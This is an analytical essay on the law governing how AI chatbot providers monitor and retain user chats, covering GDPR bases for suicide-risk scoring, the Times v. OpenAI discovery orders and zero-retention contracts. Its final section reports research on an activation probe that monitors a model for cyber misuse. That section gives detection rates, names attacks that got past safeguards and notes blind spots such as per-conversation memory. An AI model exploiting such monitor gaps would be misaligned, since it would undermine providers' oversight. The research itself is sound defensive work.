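Article 6 requires one of six legal grounds for every use of personal data. Consent is one of them, but it is impractical for detecting fraud because fraudsters are unlikely to give it. Legitimate interests, in Article 6(1)(f), is the ground that fits most safety monitoring. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how regulators should apply this ground to the training and use of AI models. The Irish regulator had asked for the opinion because the national authorities had no common position.

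The controller must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and "real and present, not speculative". The EDPB's examples include detecting fraudulent behaviour and improving threat detection in an information system. Suicide prevention isn't among them, but it would be strange to call it illegitimate, and the EDPB says that using AI to identify harmful content online can support people's right to mental integrity.

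Next, the processing must be necessary, meaning that it achieves its purpose and that no less intrusive method would do so. If an automated score is enough to trigger the helpline message, the provider's employees do not need to read the chat. The EDPB tells regulators to look closely at the amount of personal data processed, and it accepts that technical safeguards short of full anonymisation can help a controller meet the necessity test. Replacing account numbers with codes before analysts see the scores would be one such safeguard.

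The last step is a balancing test, which weighs the provider's interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. Benefits to the user count in the provider's favour. The provider's case is weaker if the data is very private, covers many people, or concerns children or other vulnerable people, or if the processing could have serious consequences for them. The EDPB warns that large-scale data collection for training may make people feel watched and censor themselves. The same worry applies to the suicide score, perhaps more strongly, because a user who knows about it may stop confiding in the chatbot and have nobody else to tell.

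Users' reasonable expectations also matter, and mentioning a practice in the privacy policy does not settle whether users expect it. Someone who writes about wanting to die would probably not be surprised to see a helpline number, but might well be shocked to learn that the provider was tracking their mood over six weeks. If users' interests outweigh the provider's, the provider can add protections beyond those the law already requires, such as an unconditional opt-out. The EDPB also suggests that regulators consider whether the provider has published its balancing test.

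On this reasoning, the helpline message and the monthly count should pass the test fairly comfortably. Following an account over weeks is less certain to pass, and depends on the developer keeping the data only briefly and tightly limiting who can see it. But this test covers only ordinary personal data, and a suicide score falls outside that category.

### Health data

Article 9 forbids processing special categories of personal data, including health data, unless a listed exception applies. Health data includes data about mental health, and it is hard to argue that a score meant to identify people at risk of suicide falls outside it. Legitimate interests is not a listed exception, so a provider may pass all three steps of the legitimate interests test and still have no right to compute the score. The EDPB's opinion mentions the extra protection for such data but does not explain how a safety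 classifier could comply with it.

The available exceptions are poorly suited to scanning chats for suicide risk. Explicit consent would work for users who agree, but the provider must let people refuse, and those at greatest risk may be the ones who do. The exception for protecting someone's vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. It might cover a user who is losing consciousness after an overdose, but it cannot cover scanning millions of people who are able to consent.

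A further exception allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its law permits some processing without consent to safeguard children and adults at risk. Laws differ among EU countries. In 2017, Facebook introduced software to detect suicidal posts around the world, except in the EU.

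Other EU legislation pushes providers to look for signs of harm. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, based on its 159 million monthly users (Kitson, 2026, *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*). Services in this class must assess risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and take steps to reduce them. OpenAI would probably need to measure distress in some form to do this. But the Act does not explicitly permit providers to score every user's health, and the duty to assess risks does not obviously imply that permission. A cautious provider would use samples, surveys and aggregate counts to meet the duty before keeping histories of individuals.

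Misuse classifiers mostly avoid the problem of processing health data. A score for malware or payment fraud reveals nothing about a user's health, so a provider can rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for processing it. However, Article 10 of the GDPR separately protects data about criminal offences, so the provider should record that an account broke its rules rather than label the user a criminal.

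### Deletion requests

People can ask a controller to erase their data when the controller no longer needs it, when they withdraw consent or when the processing was unlawful. They can also object to processing that relies on legitimate interests. The controller must then stop, unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests or it needs the data for legal claims. A banned fraudster who objects to the record of the ban will probably lose, but a user who wants an old suicide-risk score removed has a much better case, especially if the provider has already shown them a helpline number and has nothing further to do.

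When a user requests erasure, the provider must delete any score still linked to the account as well as the chat, because the score is also personal data. The request does not cover monthly totals in which nobody is identifiable, so the provider need not recalculate past totals when a user leaves. Erasure has exceptions, including one for legal obligations under EU or member-state law, but an American court's preservation order could still conflict with an erasure request.

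### Statistics, research and security

Some rules are looser for statistics and scientific research. Reusing data for these purposes counts as compatible with the original purpose, and controllers may store data for longer if they use it only for statistics or research. They may also refuse to erase data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, such as pseudonymisation, and requires researchers to use data that no longer identifies anyone wherever that would serve the purpose.

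The monthly count fits the statistical exemption well. Under Recital 162, statistical results are aggregate data and should not be used to support decisions about a particular person. Following one account in order to intervene is therefore not statistics, even if the provider also produces statistics from the same database. Article 89 does not itself supply a legal ground. The provider still needs one under Article 6 and, for health data, an exception under Article 9. The research exception in Article 9 also depends on EU or national law.

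It is less clear whether a company's internal study counts as scientific research. The term is broad under the GDPR and includes privately funded work. A study with a written protocol, a research question and published methods has a good claim to qualify, but product analytics later relabelled as research does not.

Article 32 requires security in proportion to the risk, and leaking a table of users with high suicide scores could seriously harm them. The provider should encrypt the table, store the account numbers separately and restrict who can combine the two. It also needs access logs, because without them it cannot tell who has opened the table. Recital 49 accepts that network security can be a legitimate interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. This supports keeping login times and IP addresses for a while, but gives little support for keeping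 everybody's conversations in case some of them reveal an attack.

### The Italian fine

Europe's best-known attempt to enforce these rules against a chatbot was the Italian regulator's case against OpenAI, which did not settle how any of them apply. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned the service from processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign.

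According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of the leak, training its models without first identifying a legal ground, having an inadequate privacy policy and having no system to check users' ages. It also alleged that OpenAI had not carried out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier. None of these charges concerned safety monitoring, and collecting less data would not have addressed the alleged failures to report the leak and check ages.

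The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the Garante lacked jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator on cross-border matters. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, almost nine months before the Italian decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The court found no legal basis for this distinction and held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland.

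The court therefore did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, so the annulment does not vindicate OpenAI's practices. Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) argues that the underlying findings were hard to contest, though it had questioned the size of the fine. The episode leaves providers without a court ruling on what they may do with chats, and much of the work now falls to the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission.

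The Data Protection Commission often works by negotiation. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with it before launch, and a provider could take a suicide classifier through it. The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, shows the kind of result this can bring. Several companies that had planned to train models on private messages their AI agents could access have now committed not to. The regulator called such training a serious intrusion on both users and the people who write to them. The statement covers only training, so it does not forbid safety scans, but an agent that scored an inbox for suicide risk would also be assessing correspondents who did not know it was there.

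### California and Maryland

In the United States, much consumer data law comes from the states. California requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose it was collected for, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. Under the state's regulations, this depends on what an ordinary consumer would expect, the minimum information needed for the purpose, how the processing could hurt people and which safeguards reduce that risk. This is close to the GDPR's balancing test, but the business doesn't first have to choose a legal ground from a list.

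The suicide score is easier to defend in California than in the EU. Californians can limit a business's use of their sensitive information, including health information, but the regulations exempt uses that are necessary and proportionate for ensuring people's physical safety. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, without including any personal information.

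Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act is much stricter about sensitive data. It has applied to processing since April 2026, and bars a company from collecting, processing or sharing such data unless this is "strictly necessary" to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the consumer requested. The consumer's consent does not remove this requirement, whereas under the GDPR explicit consent is the most straightforward basis for processing sensitive data. The Act's definition of health data covers personal data that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental health status, so a chat about a bad week might not qualify until the company uses a classifier to score it for suicide risk.

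A provider could argue that it cannot responsibly maintain a chatbot without noticing when users are in danger, but a user might answer that they requested help with an essay, not a psychological assessment. The Act makes exceptions for immediate steps to protect someone's life and for detecting fraud and illegal activity, so the helpline message and most checks for misuse look fairly safe legally. It would be harder to argue that storing scores for six weeks is strictly necessary, and harder still to argue this for a study of whether users are becoming lonelier. The law is too new for the courts to have settled which of these uses it allows.

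### Does minimisation block safety research?

Companies and their advisers often present data minimisation as an obstacle. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, complains in *Artificial Intelligence* that legal frameworks often restrict the use of sensitive data. Safety researchers have good reason to make a similar complaint, because detecting rare harms requires large samples and nobody can search deleted chats for a harm they did not foresee.

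Data minimisation limits data to what a purpose requires, not to a fixed amount. If detecting a change takes 740,000 conversations, then scoring 740,000 is not excessive. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applies this logic to bias in AI models. A developer may process personal data to avoid bias if it states that purpose clearly and specifically, and if anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. By the same reasoning, a provider could score a large sample to answer a stated safety question, turn the scores into totals and delete the individual scores.

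Whether a provider may keep old chats depends largely on how good a less intrusive alternative has to be before the provider must use it. The EDPB compares the provider's plan with alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively". Under that standard, a researcher could defend keeping some old chats, because totals cannot be rescored with a better classifier. But the EDPB also quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court of Justice in a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign residents. He said an alternative need not be the most effective one, as long as it performs adequately. Monthly totals, with an overlap between old and new classifiers, would probably be adequate for following a trend, and the provider would then have to delete the chats. An advocate general's opinion does not bind the Court, but a provider that relies on the "just as effectively"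 standard is taking a risk.

The complaint seems overstated for counting known harms, since a clear purpose and early aggregation meet most of the requirements of data minimisation. It is stronger for discovering unforeseen harms, because a provider that keeps everything in case something turns up has trouble showing a "real and present" interest. The provider could instead ask volunteers to let it keep their chats for research, though volunteers may differ from other users. Volunteers can also give explicit consent to the use of their health data. Early aggregation cannot replace that consent, because the provider has to process the health data to produce the scores it aggregates.

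## What happens when a court orders chats kept or handed over

A court can override the deletion periods a provider has promised its users, and sometimes those that privacy law requires. In American lawsuits this happens during discovery, the stage before trial when each side has to give the other relevant evidence. A preservation order makes a company keep potential evidence it would otherwise delete, and a production order makes it hand evidence over. OpenAI has received both in the copyright lawsuit The New York Times brought against it and Microsoft in late 2023.

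The Times, other news publishers and a group of authors say that OpenAI trained its models on their work without permission. The publishers also say that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces their articles. OpenAI relies on fair use, an exception in American copyright law that depends partly on what the copying is for and how it affects the market for the original. The publishers wanted to see people's chats to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces articles and what else people do with it.

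### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025 the publishers asked for an order making OpenAI keep all its chat logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge managing the exchange of evidence in the case, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. The company replied that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws provided for it. By May it still had not said whether it would set anything aside without an order, and the publishers were arguing that it had deleted a great many chats. On 13 May, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

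OpenAI asked Judge Wang to reconsider her order to keep deleted chats. It argued that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. That would be true if people who delete chats used ChatGPT in the same way as everyone else. Wang refused on 16 May. She quoted an example she had given in January, in which a user gets round the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. A sample of the remaining chats would then understate the copying. She did not decide whether the order was proportionate.

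Sidney Stein, the district judge who can overrule Wang, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some people would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI had objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that no evidence justified such a sweeping order. The inference is plausible, but we can't tell from it whether there are enough of these users to change the result.

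Some users tried to object, but the court turned them away because they were not parties to the lawsuit, according to TechRound. One of them feared that the publishers would make deleted chats public, Ars Technica's *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* reported. Wang had said at a hearing in May that this would not happen and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

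The order affected people with ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, including their temporary chats, and ordinary API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), according to an OpenAI notice quoted in the developer Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. OpenAI stored no data under ZDR, so it had nothing to preserve. Wang's two-page order names no exceptions, but the court clarified its scope at a later hearing. Someone who asked about a divorce from a personal Plus account therefore had less protection than someone who asked from an employer's Enterprise account.

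OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that Wang approved on 9 October. The company still had to keep most of what it had already set aside. It also had to preserve data linked to more than 90 websites that the publishers had flagged, and to negotiate if they wanted to add others.

### Deleted chats from Europe

The order put OpenAI in a difficult position in Europe because of the right to erasure. In a letter to Wang dated 14 May 2025, OpenAI complained that it would have to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It complied while it appealed, so for four and a half months it kept chats that Europeans had asked it to delete.

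Under the October agreement, OpenAI no longer had to keep chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The exclusion depends on where a request came from, so it may not cover a German who used ChatGPT on holiday in Florida. The parties negotiated the exclusion, and neither judge ruled that European law limits what an American court can make a company keep.

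### Twenty million chats

The production dispute mainly concerned other chats, which OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI said in its objection of 10 December 2025 that the publishers picked the conversations from a list of metadata it had given them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the conversations as a random sample of consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024.

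The sample had to be large because the publishers were looking for something rare. They estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Both sides discussed sampling in terms of Cochran's formula, which gives the number of conversations *n* needed to estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *e*:

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

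For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. If one conversation in 100,000 is relevant (*p* = 0.00001), a sample of 20 million gives a margin of about 0.0000014. The publishers would expect to find 200 relevant conversations, give or take 28, which is good enough for a rough rate. With 1.4 billion conversations, they would expect 14,000, give or take about 230. The formula shows why software might need to search millions of chats, but it doesn't justify giving lawyers the text of all of them.

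OpenAI says it offered a sample in which to search for relevant chats, while the publishers say it agreed to hand over the whole sample. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, without deciding who was right about the agreement. She cited a California case in which music publishers obtained an entire sample of 5 million records of people's prompts and Claude's answers. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily, so the California court had never weighed users' privacy against a demand for the whole sample. Wang refused to reconsider on 3 December and soon extended the order to the authors' side. Stein affirmed her rulings on 5 January 2026.

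### Why privacy did not prevail

American courts require evidence to be relevant and its production to be proportionate to the needs of the case. Chats that reproduce an article are relevant to the claim of copying. Wang found the other chats relevant too, because OpenAI's fair use defence rests partly on the argument that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' work. To test that argument, the publishers would need to look at ordinary use, including chats about private matters such as a rash or a tax bill.

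On proportionality, Wang called users' privacy concerns "sincere" but found that three safeguards met them: cutting the number of chats from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifiers, and a protective order limiting how recipients may use the evidence. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein as agreeing that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. He reviewed her rulings only for clear error or a mistake of law, so he did not have to decide whether he would have balanced them the same way.

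OpenAI's best precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 case in which an appeals court blocked the wholesale disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls involving hundreds of innocent people. It wanted the judge to limit disclosure to relevant conversations. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026), Stein considered users' privacy interests weaker because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their chats to OpenAI, whereas the callers did not know they were being recorded. That is a real difference, but it doesn't make the chats less personal, and people who told OpenAI about their marriages did not choose to share that with a newspaper's lawyers.

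OpenAI had also proposed a less intrusive method. The parties would find the few hundred relevant chats using search terms and n-gram matching, which detects runs of words shared with an article, and OpenAI would hand over those chats. For everything else, classifiers would estimate what people use ChatGPT for. In its December objection, OpenAI pointed out that Wang had already told the parties to study API logs through classifiers and other non-content information to avoid privacy problems. She had also refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models, which the paper claimed were covered by journalists' legal protection for sources.

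Stein answered that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method, or to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's. That settled the legal objection but left largely open whether OpenAI's proposal would have worked. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives a practical reason to doubt it, which is that if one side controls the search tool and the matching rules, the other cannot check what the search missed. For example, n-gram matching would probably miss a close paraphrase that saves someone from reading the article. The court could have asked a neutral expert to run both sides' searches, which would have addressed much of this worry without giving either side's lawyers the remaining chats.

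### What de-identification leaves exposed

OpenAI ran the 20 million chats through a tool that removes names, contact details and numerical identifiers such as account numbers. Retrieving, decompressing and cleaning the chats took more than two months. Wang called the de-identification "exhaustive" in the November order, but OpenAI employees had testified that the tool was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone. A de-identified chat can still contain medical details, confidential source code, trading strategies or the user's account of an immigration problem.

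OpenAI had a reason to stress the weakness of its tool, because it was trying to avoid handing over the chats. In public it was more reassuring, and told users it would remove personal information from the sample, according to Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*. The statements are compatible if "personal information" means only names and numbers, though many users would take it to mean more. The Times said no user's privacy was at risk.

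OpenAI cited AOL as an example of how someone might identify a user. In 2006 the internet company published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters worked out who one of them was. The comparison somewhat overstates the risk, because AOL had grouped each person's searches under one number, while the ChatGPT sample consists of randomly chosen conversations. If the sample came from a pool of 20 billion conversations, it contains one in a thousand, and a user with 500 conversations would have about a 39% chance of appearing in it. Few people would appear often enough for a reader to piece together their lives, but one long conversation may be enough to identify someone if it contains a CV or a letter to a landlord.

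The protective order reduces the risk of a public leak by barring recipients from passing the chats to outsiders, a restriction AOL could not impose once it had published its file. But the publishers' lawyers and experts can still read the chats, and the people who wrote them had no chance to object beforehand. Each extra recipient also has to store the data securely.

### Another 88 million, and a dispute over deletion

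On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, according to the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the collections as recently discovered. The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they may contain more copying than later chats. Wang told the two sides to agree on how to de-identify the logs.

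In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, which they accuse of hiding and destroying evidence. They say OpenAI claimed for two years that it could not search its training data and chat logs for their articles, until one of its employees contradicted this under questioning. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false" and says it is defending its users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). Wang told the parties to propose a timetable for their arguments (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026). In November the publishers were also waiting to hear whether Stein would decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

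Part of the dispute is about compression. OpenAI compresses old conversations for long-term storage, and says it must decompress and process every one before it can search their text. According to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*, the publishers accused the company of compressing tens of billions of logs on 24 occasions since the lawsuit began, making them "functionally unavailable". Storing chats in a form that is hard to search may protect users from casual snooping, but a court can suspect the company of making them hard to search on purpose.

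Routine deletion carries a similar risk. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can penalise a company that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence when it should have expected a lawsuit. A provider can sensibly adopt a 30-day limit on keeping chats before any dispute arises, but it will have trouble justifying the limit as data minimisation if it introduces it the week after someone sues.

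### Whether chats can be privileged

The law protects what people say in some relationships, even when it is relevant to a case. Attorney-client privilege, for example, covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a judge in the same New York court, held that the defendant Heppner could not claim this privilege for documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

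One of Rakoff's reasons was that the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and to disclose user data to third parties, including government regulators, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. He also cited a ruling in the OpenAI case for the view that people lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclose to an AI company that keeps them. Rakoff declined to protect everything a client writes independently with a lawsuit in mind, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn't Privileged* (2026).

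A provider's monitoring terms can therefore weaken its users' position in court, even if nobody reads their chats. The same reasoning suggests that users would have a better claim to confidentiality if the service neither stored their chats nor trained on them. But the chatbot would still not be a lawyer, and one district judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the preservation order by proposing an "AI privilege". He said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The comparison partly fits, since people ask chatbots about the same illnesses and legal troubles. But lawyers and doctors also owe professional duties to their clients and patients. And a privilege would only restrict evidence in legal proceedings, so it would not stop OpenAI from reading chats or a thief from stealing them.

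OpenAI would also benefit from a privilege that kept chats away from people suing it. If the privilege belonged to the user, as attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, an injured user could waive it and use the chats as evidence in a lawsuit, but the Times would need waivers from millions of users. The privilege would also need an exception for safety monitoring, or at least a rule that an automated check does not destroy confidentiality. Otherwise, the provider would have to choose between protecting its users' legal position and looking for signs of danger.

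### A safety archive as evidence

A provider that keeps chats to detect harm cannot promise that it will use them only for that. OpenAI's report on government requests for user data says that governments and police made 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of them, affecting 84 accounts. It also received 224 requests for other data and disclosed data in response to 146, affecting 307 accounts. It received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The Times case involved far more conversations, but they had no names attached, whereas a police request is usually about a particular person.

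Safety scores can make an archive more useful to outsiders. OpenAI can argue that a search for chats about suicide is too burdensome if it has to decompress billions of chats to find them, but the search may take minutes if it has already stored a score for every chat with the account number. A parent in a custody dispute could ask for the other parent's self-harm scores, and a prosecutor might want a list of accounts flagged for a certain kind of drug question. A judge might refuse either request, but the provider cannot know this when it designs the database. In the Times case, both groups of plaintiffs have already requested and received classifier data about ChatGPT's behaviour.

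Shortening the retention period helps more against some orders than others. The table assumes that an order to stop deleting chats lasts 136 days, as OpenAI's did from 13 May to 26 September 2025.

| Normal retention | Days of chats held when the order arrives | Days of chats held when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | 0 | 0 |
| 7 days | 7 | 143 |
| 30 days | 30 | 166 |

If a court demands only the chats that exist today, a 7-day retention limit exposes about 77% fewer days of chats than a 30-day limit. By the end of a long preservation order, the difference shrinks to 14%. The data that the Times wanted kept goes back to April, a month before the order, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The 30-day limit probably explains why. Under an open-ended order, whether the provider stores the text at all matters much more than whether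 it normally keeps it for one week or four.

Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that if AI companies "really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". This is a little unfair to consumer apps, whose users often want to return to old chats. The criticism applies better to second copies, such as abuse logs and training archives, which users can't see or delete.

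Deleting everything would also protect providers from claims by people they harmed. Suppose a family believes a chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide. They may find the conversation on the relative's phone, but only the provider can show whether its classifier flagged the danger and whether anyone acted on the warning. If the provider deletes those records after 30 days, the family may never prove that it ignored a warning. Many harms also take longer than that to develop, as the accounts of mental-health harm described earlier suggest.

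This is a strong reason to keep some records, but not to keep everyone's chats. The family needs one person's history, and a random sample of 20 million conversations would probably not contain much of it. A provider could let users keep and export their own chats, and store a short record of each serious warning and how the provider responded. It could also keep a hash of each conversation so a court could check whether someone had altered an exported copy. None of this would help if the user had deleted the chat, or if the classifier had missed the danger and produced no warning.

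For cases that do reach court, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a chosen user, region or product. A provider with such a system could stop deleting the relative's chats as soon as the family complains, while still deleting everyone else's. This ability would be less useful to a plaintiff like the Times, which doesn't know in advance whose chats contain the evidence.

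## What zero-retention contracts hide, and the attempt to require 30 days of storage

The preservation order in the Times case did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had stored none of their chats. For the same reason, OpenAI cannot review those chats later to see whether somebody used them to plan a break-in. How much this matters depends on what ZDR removes, which is less than the name suggests, and on how much a provider can learn while a request is running.

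### What the provider still has

A business has to ask for ZDR, and the provider can refuse. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for getting their own users to follow its policies, so customers take on part of the monitoring. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic approves each organisation separately, so a company that sets up a second organisation under the same account has to ask again. Anthropic's standard arrangement covers the API and some uses of the programming tool Claude Code, but not the Claude chat interface that businesses buy for their staff.

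Some features cannot work without storage. ZDR customers can generally still use them, but the data then follows the feature's own retention rule.

| Feature | How long OpenAI keeps the data | How long Anthropic keeps the data |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Batches of requests for later processing | Until the customer deletes them | 29 days |
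| Code run on the provider's servers | Until the temporary workspace expires | Up to 30 days |
| Agents that the provider hosts | Until the customer deletes the data | Until the customer deletes the transcripts |

A developer can unknowingly use features that a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement doesn't cover. For example, newer versions of Claude's web search filter results by running code, so they fall outside ZDR unless the developer turns the filtering off.

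The two companies also make different exceptions for suspicious content. OpenAI's covers the images of possible child sexual abuse mentioned earlier, which its classifier looks for when a customer uploads a file. Anthropic's is much wider and lets the company keep any flagged chat for up to two years, even under ZDR. Anthropic can therefore check whether those chats were flagged correctly, but it cannot check the ones the classifier missed.

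Most of what remains is data about the requests. OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing records as "system data", separate from customer content. It also puts schemas in this category, which are the templates customers write to fix the format of an answer. A schema can reveal something about the business that wrote it, for example if it has a field for HIV status. Anthropic caches schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use and warns healthcare customers to keep patient information out of them.

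Under ZDR, Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. With those results and an account number, it could maintain the kind of running score described earlier without storing prompts.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for certain models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It can then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. This is far less intrusive than storing every customer's chats, but OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first. A bank whose password had been stolen would welcome the notice, but it would give a customer that is itself the attacker time to leave, and OpenAI could not recover what it had already deleted.

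### Detection while the request runs

A provider can score a request without storing its text, and some detectors that work this way are now very good. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Reflection AI in November 2026, describes one for cyber misuse. The usual detector is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the conversation, but running one at every step is slow and expensive. Reflection AI's detector is instead a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the main model as it processes each token. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, while Beam, the model it monitors, has roughly 500 billion. With 64 people using Beam at once, running the probe on an extra chip reduced the model's output by only 0.6%.

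The researchers collected long transcripts of AI agents at work, some from deployed systems and some from an automated attacker. A language model divided each transcript into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless. The researchers trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks, then tested it on 6,282 new transcripts containing about 25,000 harmful chunks.

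Any detector catches more harm if it is allowed more false alarms, so the researchers set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless transcripts in a separate validation set, then did the same at 1%. The text monitor in the table is Kimi K3, a language model from Moonshot.

| Result on the test transcripts | Probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
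| Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Transcripts containing harm caught, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Transcripts containing harm caught, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless chunks wrongly flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |

At the 5% setting, the two detectors are almost equally good at detecting that a transcript contains harm. The probe is much better at locating it, which a provider needs in order to interrupt the harmful part and let the rest continue. In one transcript, a user told an agent to finish "offboarding" a billing system by overwriting its ledger with random data. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's response, while Kimi K3 flagged neither. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, but it still did better at equal false-alarm rates. Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model not trained specifically for this task, so the result does not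 show that probes beat text monitors in general. On a set of short, isolated requests, the text monitors were better at low false-alarm rates.

The probe raised its first alert before or during the first harmful chunk in about two-thirds of the harmful transcripts, raised it later in 28%, and raised none in 6%. The researchers also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. Without the probe, 8.27% of all attempts had succeeded, and with it, 0.56% succeeded unflagged. But the attacking software had never faced the probe, and a real attacker could learn from being blocked. Even in the replay, at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

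Since the probe reads the model's activity as it happens, a provider could run it under ZDR. But the probe's memory resets at the start of each conversation, so it would miss cases like one Axios reported from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each conversation might score low. A high score also does not show whether the user had the company's permission to test its defences, or whether anything happened afterwards.

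False alarms are harder to deal with under ZDR too. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Suppose one session in 1,000 is an attack and the probe catches 94% of attacks. In 100,000 sessions, it would flag 94 attacks and about 560 harmless sessions, so roughly six in seven flags would be wrong. An investigator would normally read the flagged sessions to find the real attacks. If the provider has kept no text, it has to warn or block many honest customers, or raise the threshold and miss more attacks.

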